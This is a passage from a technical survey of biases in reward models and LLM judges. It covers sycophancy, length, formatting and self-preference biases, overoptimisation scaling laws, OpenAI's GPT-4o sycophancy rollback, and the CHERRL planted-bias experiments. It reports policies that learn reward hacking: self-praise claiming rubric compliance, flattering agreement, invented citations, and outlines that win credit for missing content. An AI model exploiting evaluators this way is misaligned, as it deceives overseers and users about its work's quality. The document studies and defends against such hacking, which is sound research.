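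The reward models were more clearly at fault on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the amount of a feature had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) but a positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The human verdicts cover only 100 pairs per feature.

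*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To test for length bias, it paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually picked the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, erred the other way and more often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

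All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and every model scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without doubt.

To test how agreement with the user affects a reward model's scores, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that the model scored correctly when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

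| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

A perfect model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The best model still changed a correct verdict in almost a quarter of cases because a user suggested something else. All these questions have known answers, so the audit doesn't measure agreement on matters of judgement, where it is harder to tell when agreeing is a mistake.

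How such a preference spreads to the policy follows from the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose a customer wrongly believes that the shop charged twice, and 20% of the original policy's replies agree. If those replies score one point more than the rest and $\tau$ is 0.5, their weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and their share rises to 65%. Halving $\tau$ raises it to 93%. If they score one point less than the rest and $\tau$ is 0.5, their share falls to 3%.

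Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that, in general, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average of $e^{r/\tau}$ than correcting ones. Agreement can therefore increase even when agreeing responses have a lower average reward, because the exponential gives a few very high scores a large weight.

To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user holds a false belief and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-$n$). Larger samples made agreement more common on the prompts where reward models favoured it and less common on the others. A reward model can therefore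 make a policy more sycophantic on a large minority of prompts even if it makes the policy more honest on most. The experiment supports the mechanism well, although it tests selection among responses and not a full training run.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to carefully measure what happens as a policy keeps gaining reward. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

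They measured the policy's movement by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier a response is under the new policy than under the old one. It starts at zero, and for best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed one formula for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

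In both, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold score would peak 1.25 above its starting value, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Beyond that point the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

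Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but four passes over the same data did not. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

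Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the reward model will keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. Random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread as true quality, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality would still rise.

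Two later studies extended the result:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts took the place of the gold score. Overoptimisation is therefore not peculiar to reinforcement learning.
- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the rule for data that Gao and colleagues had not found. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Multiplying the data by 500 raises that quantity by only 40%.

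Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels. The same rule still fitted, though less closely, which supports the view that inconsistent raters are a smaller problem than biased ones. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

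Studies that use a gold reward model measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If raters favour flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will also score flattery highly, and its score can rise while the answers get worse.

### Why errors at the top matter most

Optimisation concentrates on the responses with the highest scores, so a reward model's mistakes there have the most influence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive how much. They assume that the true rewards of the original policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy gives out the same set of scores but may attach them to the wrong responses. The drift from the original policy then depends only on the penalty weight $\tau$, whatever mistakes the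 proxy makes. Putting numbers into their formula gives these average true rewards:

| $\tau$ | KL divergence | Correct proxy | Worst half in reverse order | Best half in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The original policy averages 0.50. A proxy that misorders the worst half of responses soon does no harm, because the policy stops producing them. Misordering the best half instead produces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Both proxies misrank the same number of pairs, so overall accuracy would not distinguish them.

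The result assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two equally good letters always receive the same score. Length bias and formatting bias violate this assumption. The result shows where errors do the most harm, but it doesn't cover every kind of error.

Reward models are probably less accurate when comparing excellent responses. These are rare among a policy's own samples, which supply much of the training data, and the differences between them are subtle. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 responses from other sources, such as stronger models, did not make a preference reward model better at guiding the policy, though they note that other developers have succeeded with up to 20 million samples. They turned to rubrics instead, but those had the same weakness at first. Rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker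 model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, counting ties as errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a more extreme case. They model the proxy reward as true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential rate. They prove that some policies can then get arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely moving from the original policy and barely improving true quality.

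Suppose one meaningless response in a billion has a score 1,000 points too high. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward for a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If the error is heavy-tailed, a more extreme response always exists that gives more reward per unit of KL divergence. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty instead raises true quality without limit.

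The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, although one result was ambiguous. They searched for text with the highest possible score. Making the best text they found 1% of a policy's output would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But they say that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, so the reassuring part of the theory may not apply.

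Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. GRPO already does something similar, since one response in a group of 16 can have an advantage of at most 3.9, however extreme its score. Neither remedy helps with the failure that Zhang and colleagues describe, because the scores in that case never exceed 1.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

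The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

People tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward will be more biased towards sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. This would explain why thumbs-up feedback is risky, since it comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly.

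OpenAI's evaluations before the release did not detect the problem. The standard test results were good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Such trials are partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one shared some of the bias of the reward it was meant to check. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because users had responded well, which it later said was the wrong decision.

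By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release, even when its metrics are good.

The common account that blames the episode on thumbs-up buttons goes further than the evidence. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, blames a combination of changes, and published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, which is the problem of pooled preferences on a very large scale.

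### How well the remedies work

The most common protection is a KL penalty, which limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward. It can prevent the worst outcomes, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance from the original policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

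New comparisons can do that if raters judge the policy's current outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total movement into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Collecting human labels for each round is expensive, and any bias shared by every group of raters would remain.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, often cautiously. Suppose three models give a good letter 6, 6 and 6, and give a letter that uses a misleading trick 9, 8 and 2. Averaging the scores ranks the misleading letter higher, while taking the minimum ranks the good letter higher. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but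 do not eliminate reward hacking".

If all three models had given the trick at least 8, taking the minimum would have favoured it too. That could easily happen, because models trained on the same comparisons tend to share biases. All five models in Fein and colleagues' audit penalised expressions of doubt, so combining them would not remove that bias. An ensemble might do better on length, where the older and newer models erred in opposite directions.

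Length correction targets a single known bias, for example by subtracting points for every extra token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using the top-ranked reward model from the audit. The penalty shortened responses, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

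They conclude that removing one bias pushed the policy towards another, because the reward model also gives confident answers higher scores. Brevity itself may explain part of the result, since a shorter answer has less room to express doubt or show working. In either case, measuring length alone would have suggested success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a real correction from the replacement of one bias with another, even if the tester knows every response's true quality. The tester has to examine what the trained policy writes and measure features besides the one corrected. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success.

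Correcting the reward model itself has helped modestly. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in a model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. When they selected the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The technique could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones, or causing other harm. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the biased response loses. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark held up.

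*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods, and may have made it worse. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing responses to stop agreement from growing, but they have not trained a model this way. This method would need a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

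## How the biases of LLM judges enter training

A designer can write instructions for an LLM judge that specify what to reward and what to ignore, which is impossible with a preference reward model. The judge still has biases that its instructions don't mention. A bias affects training only if it changes how responses in a group score relative to each other and the policy can produce the feature that triggers it. Both conditions depend partly on how the responses are presented to the judge.

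### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge reads one response and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same prompt and names the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) treats rubric grading as a separate format, but like a pointwise judge, a rubric grader needs only one response.

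GRPO can use either pointwise or pairwise judgments. For a group of 16 responses, pointwise judging takes 16 calls. Comparing every pair takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each response with one fixed reference response takes fewer calls than comparing every pair.

Pointwise scores are often too coarse to separate responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. Responses with tied scores get the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing about which is better. When the same judge compared responses directly, it almost always picked a winner and recovered differences the scores had hidden. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also found that judges agree much more about which response is better than about what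 score each deserves.

When an LLM judge prefers one response to another, the two may not really differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of responses differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when asked to compare them, but often changed its choice when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) made some responses more assertive, wordy or sycophantic and found that this changed pairwise verdicts more often than absolute scores.

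These results are compatible if comparing responses magnifies every difference between them, whether real or superficial. GRPO similarly magnifies differences between pointwise scores when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Pointwise judging therefore protects training from a superficial feature only if that feature does not change the score at all.

### How large the biases are

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* uses the same method to test most of the familiar biases. It takes pairs of responses that people have ranked, adds a superficial feature to the worse response and removes it from the better one. To test position bias, it moves the worse response into the first slot. It then counts how many of the judge's correct verdicts become wrong. The table shows these percentages for five recent judges, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as a historical comparison.

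| Judge | Position | Length | Formatting | Authority | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.8 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 26.9 |

The percentages overstate the biases somewhat, because judges also change their verdicts for no clear reason. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

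**Position.** *Judging the Judges* showed five judges two identical responses and found almost no preference for either position. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) swapped the order of real chatbot responses and found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept its verdict 87% of the time, Gemma 4 84% and gpt-oss-120b 80%. The first test is easier because a judge can declare identical responses a tie. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second.

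Position bias doesn't directly affect training when the judge scores one response alone. In pairwise training, randomizing the order turns the bias into noise, because the policy can't control which position its response gets. If the policy's response always comes first, every response in the group gets roughly the same bonus, which GRPO mostly cancels.

*Judging the Judges* measured length bias by padding responses without adding content, then subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Every response has a length, so a policy can always exploit this bias, but whether its responses get longer or shorter depends on the judge. Training with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge would push the policy towards shorter responses.

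**Formatting.** With the same measure and identical content, four of the five judges preferred markdown to plain prose by 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o preferred it by 0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Yet when Yin and colleagues added professional formatting to a wrong answer, their three judges still chose the plain correct answer 91% to 98% of the time. Formatting seems to matter most when the responses differ little in other ways, which is common in open-ended writing and in a GRPO group whose responses have become alike. A policy can add headings to almost any response, so this bias can easily affect training.

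**Authority.** Yin and colleagues added invented citations to wrong answers and paired them with plain correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 only 51%. The corresponding error rates are much higher than those in the table, partly because they include questions the judge would have got wrong anyway. A policy can invent a citation more easily than find a real one, so training could reward fabrication.

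**Flattery.** The table's figures come from worse responses rewritten to agree with or flatter the user, and range from 8% to 15% for the four larger recent judges. This bias can affect a judge whether it scores responses alone or in pairs, and the policy can easily exploit it by agreeing whenever a user states an opinion.

**Self-preference.** A judge may rate its own responses highly because they are better or because it is lenient with all responses. To control for both, Pombal and colleagues measure how often the judge wrongly passes criteria that a response objectively fails, then divide the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

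On IFEval, most of the 12 judges had ratios slightly above 1, but few of the differences were statistically clear. On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by rubric, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick judged its own answers more harshly, with a ratio of 0.71. Hiding the author's name probably won't help much, because in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the names slightly reduced self-preference.

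All the responses in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for belonging to the judge's family would cancel out, but leniency towards failures would not. If a judge's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 30% on its own family's responses while its false-negative rate stays at 5%, $J$ falls from 0.75 to 0.65 and learning slows. A policy might also get higher rewards by imitating the judge's style, but Pombal and colleagues did not train one to test this.

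**Self-praise.** An LLM judge can rate a response as complete because the response says it is. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from training on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One response to a request for a derivation stated that it had presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. It received full marks, while another policy's response, which gave actual formulas, received 0.648.

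### Why a small average bias can take over

Suppose one in 50 replies to the late customer praises itself, and the judge adds 0.5 to that reply's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The bias averages only 0.01 over all the replies, so it would hardly show up in a test on a fixed sample.

In a group of 16 replies, though, there is a 28% chance that at least one contains the praise. If exactly one does and the scores are otherwise equal, that reply gets an advantage of 3.9, the largest possible. According to the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 raises the share of self-praising replies from 2% to 75%. This raises the average bias from 0.01 to 0.38, although the judge hasn't changed.

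Wang, Tian and colleagues describe this as search pressure that drives a policy into an evaluator's blind spots, where high scores are easier to get. Testing the evaluator on responses from before training reveals little about those blind spots.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the same process with naturally occurring errors. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, according to their panel of stronger judges. The whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

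Part of that rise could occur without exploitation, because wrong credit becomes a larger share of new credit as a policy runs out of real improvements to make. But the medical policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so the later training did harm it. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share of new credit that was wrong stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

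A judge can also make more errors when it grades a stronger policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. In the most extreme cases, judges have accepted nearly empty responses, and policies have collapsed into producing them.

### CHERRL: planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of each response or which of the judge's many biases is responsible for a high score. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a controllable environment for studying reward hacking, to make both visible. The training reward is

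$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b.$$

One judge grades the response against its rubric to produce $r_{\text{clean}}$. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B. The policy never receives the two values separately, but the researchers can track each one.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical advice. On each dataset, they did four runs, each with a bias toward a different feature: specific words, a fixed output format, a tone that includes good wishes, or self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare for the policy to find them in time.

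Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the onset to the first step at which two measures both exceeded their thresholds: the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards, and the share of top-scoring responses containing the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Run | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
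| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

### Discoverability and exploitability

Discoverability is how soon a policy finds a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain it with the odds ratio in the table, which measures whether the feature tends to accompany success at the task. They calculated it from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted a clean score above 0.5 as success. For example, if 20 of 100 successful responses and 30 of 100 unsuccessful ones contain the feature, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for the successful responses and 30/70, or about 0.43, for the unsuccessful ones. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58.

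When the odds ratio is above 1, rewarding good responses also makes the feature more common, but when it is below 1, the ordinary reward discourages the feature and the policy takes longer to find the bonus. The self-praise runs fit this account well. The order of the three earliest runs fits it less closely, and six runs are too few to separate the effect of the odds ratio from other causes, such as how common the feature was at the start.

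Exploitability is how quickly the behaviour spreads after onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format bias on VerInstruct spread more slowly, probably because the format was hard for the policy to produce. When prompted directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded 100% of the time for words, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and only 66% for format. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 had little effect on how fast the format spread.

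The self-praise bias took longest to appear and did the most damage. On IFBench, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, 27.3 after training with either the word or the format bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, in which triggers that accompanied good work did less harm than common triggers that accompanied bad work.

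On Arena-Hard, however, a general benchmark that uses a pairwise LLM judge, the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without it. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has the same preference that the policy had learned to satisfy.

### Looking for the onset in training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an LLM agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It can read the prompts, rubrics, responses, steps and overall scores, but not the clean reward or the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures that feature with its own code, and narrows down the step at which the feature became established.

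Over the six hacked runs, the best version of the agent gave estimates that were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, though 383 is still inside the range across thresholds. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined fixed samples one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, these results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

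### Do planted biases resemble natural ones?

CHERRL's bonus is large, applies to every prompt and is unrelated to quality. Natural biases are usually smaller and harder to separate from quality, and they may affect a judge's scores on only some prompts. The clean judge is also a language model with its own biases, so a fall in the clean reward is only an approximate sign of lower quality.

The self-praise runs still resemble what Wang, Shi and colleagues saw without planting anything. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of one policy's responses. When the same judge was told to give no credit for mere claims and regraded those responses, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

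A second policy, trained with the same judge but prepared differently, had only 1.7% of its responses flagged. The first had started by imitating complete answers from a larger model told to maximise its rubric score, and it probably picked up the claims there. The second had learned from the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on its own drafts. The judge's weakness was the same in both cases, so what differed was whether the policy already had the behaviour for training to reinforce. (In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the imitating policy learned to write outlines that earned credit for content they lacked.)

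Most of the natural errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued look quite different from rewarding a planted phrase. In 36% of their cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a loose match of topic. These errors have no single trigger that works on every prompt. CHERRL is therefore a good model of a policy exploiting a stock phrase, but a weaker model of a policy gradually learning to write answers that are nearly right.

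### How well the remedies work

Grading criterion by criterion narrows each question but doesn't remove the judge's biases. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics than with pairwise comparison, but about as much as with a single overall score. The self-praising policy exploited a judge that was already grading item by item. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that a fixed template is rewarded less reliably. The judge would still reward a claim that misleads it about every criterion.

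Requiring a judge to cite evidence addresses self-praise more directly. For their final evaluation, Wang, Shi and colleagues made a judge quote the passage that satisfied each content criterion, then checked that the quotation appeared in the response. They did not use this method as a training reward, so it is not yet known whether a policy trained on it would learn to get around it.

Warning the judge about a bias can make it considerably more accurate. In Yin and colleagues' tests, a warning about authority bias raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 79% to 91% and Gemma 4's from 51% to 75%. Asking the judge to review its first verdict for bias improved 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but worked less well on invented citations, where Claude corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes, compared with 62 when warned in advance. All these tests used fixed responses, mostly to questions with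 known answers. In training, a policy could switch from exploiting the bias named in the warning to exploiting another, as happened when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

Training models specifically to grade responses has had mixed results. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Auto-J and Prometheus, two older judges trained for grading, lost about 40% of their correct verdicts when the features were added. The strongest general models, several of which reason before they answer, lost 10% to 12%. In the same paper, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on examples in which a superficially attractive response is wrong lowered the share of correct verdicts it lost from 26.9% to 10.8%.

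That judge may have overcorrected, however. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but on 77.4% of the pairs in which the worse response had the attractive feature. A judge that ignored the features should do equally well on both. This one seems to have learned to treat citations and tidy formatting as signs of a bad answer, so a policy could raise its score by leaving out useful citations and formatting. Training on known biases also may not help with new ones. Yin and colleagues tested a separate model trained to detect four biases, and on three biases it wasn't trained on, it made the judge worse in five of nine cases.

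A judge from another model family should reduce self-preference, but it won't remove biases that families share, such as a preference for markdown. Panels have the same limitation. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families lowered self-preference without eliminating it, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the votes of nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

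The best evidence from actual training favours using a more accurate judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit about one-seventh as many times as GPT-4o-mini. Its mistakes fell into the same three groups in nearly the same proportions, so the policy had fewer errors to exploit, but they were of the same kinds.

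## Whether rubrics make open-ended quality checkable

It is hard to grade consistently whether a letter is good, but much easier to grade whether it gives an arrival date. A rubric replaces the hard question with a list of easier ones. The reward depends on which questions are on the list, how much each counts, and how accurately the judge answers them.

### From verdicts to a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive if the criterion describes something the response should do and negative if it describes a fault. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the description fits the response and to 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts as follows:

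$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns the weight of every good quality it has and every fault it avoids, and the reward is the share of the total weight that it earns. Here is a possible rubric for the customer reply, with the points that four replies would earn:

| Criterion | Weight | Good letter, 110 words | Good letter, 130 words | Rude letter, 110 words | "Refund." |
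|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 120 words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains "refund" exactly once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has no exclamation marks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is friendly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deals with the complaint | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Blames the customer | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.9** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

The reply "Refund." gets half marks, partly because it earns points for not blaming anyone. HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts points for faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, which would give "Refund." 3/8, or about 0.38. The choice of method makes no difference to GRPO, because for a given rubric the two scores differ only by a constant and a scaling factor, and the advantage calculation removes both.

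### Why narrower questions can help

*Soft-SVeRL* measured how much easier the narrow questions are. Its judges graded the same responses twice, once with a single overall verdict and once item by item, and IFEval's programs supplied the correct verdicts. When giving one overall verdict, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 47.7% of the responses that met every constraint and rejected 66.2% of those that did not, for a $J$ of 0.14. When grading item by item, it accepted 87.3% of satisfied constraints and rejected 71.7% of violated ones, for a $J$ of 0.59.

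The comparison makes the checklist look somewhat better than it is, because judging a whole response requires several correct verdicts. If a fully compliant response is checked against three items and the judge's errors are independent, all three verdicts are correct only 67% of the time. Some of the overall judge's apparent mistakes may also be reasonable objections to content that the programs ignore. In the paper's example, a judge rejects a list of science fiction books on the grounds that *1984* is political fiction.

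Averaging several verdicts also reduces noise. If the errors on $K$ items are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/4K$. However, partial credit gives some reward to responses that fail. Suppose a reply has three requirements, and the intended reward is 1 if it meets all three and 0 otherwise. With GPT-OSS-20B's measured rates and independent errors, the average squared error of the reward would be:

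| Requirements met | One overall verdict | Average of three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
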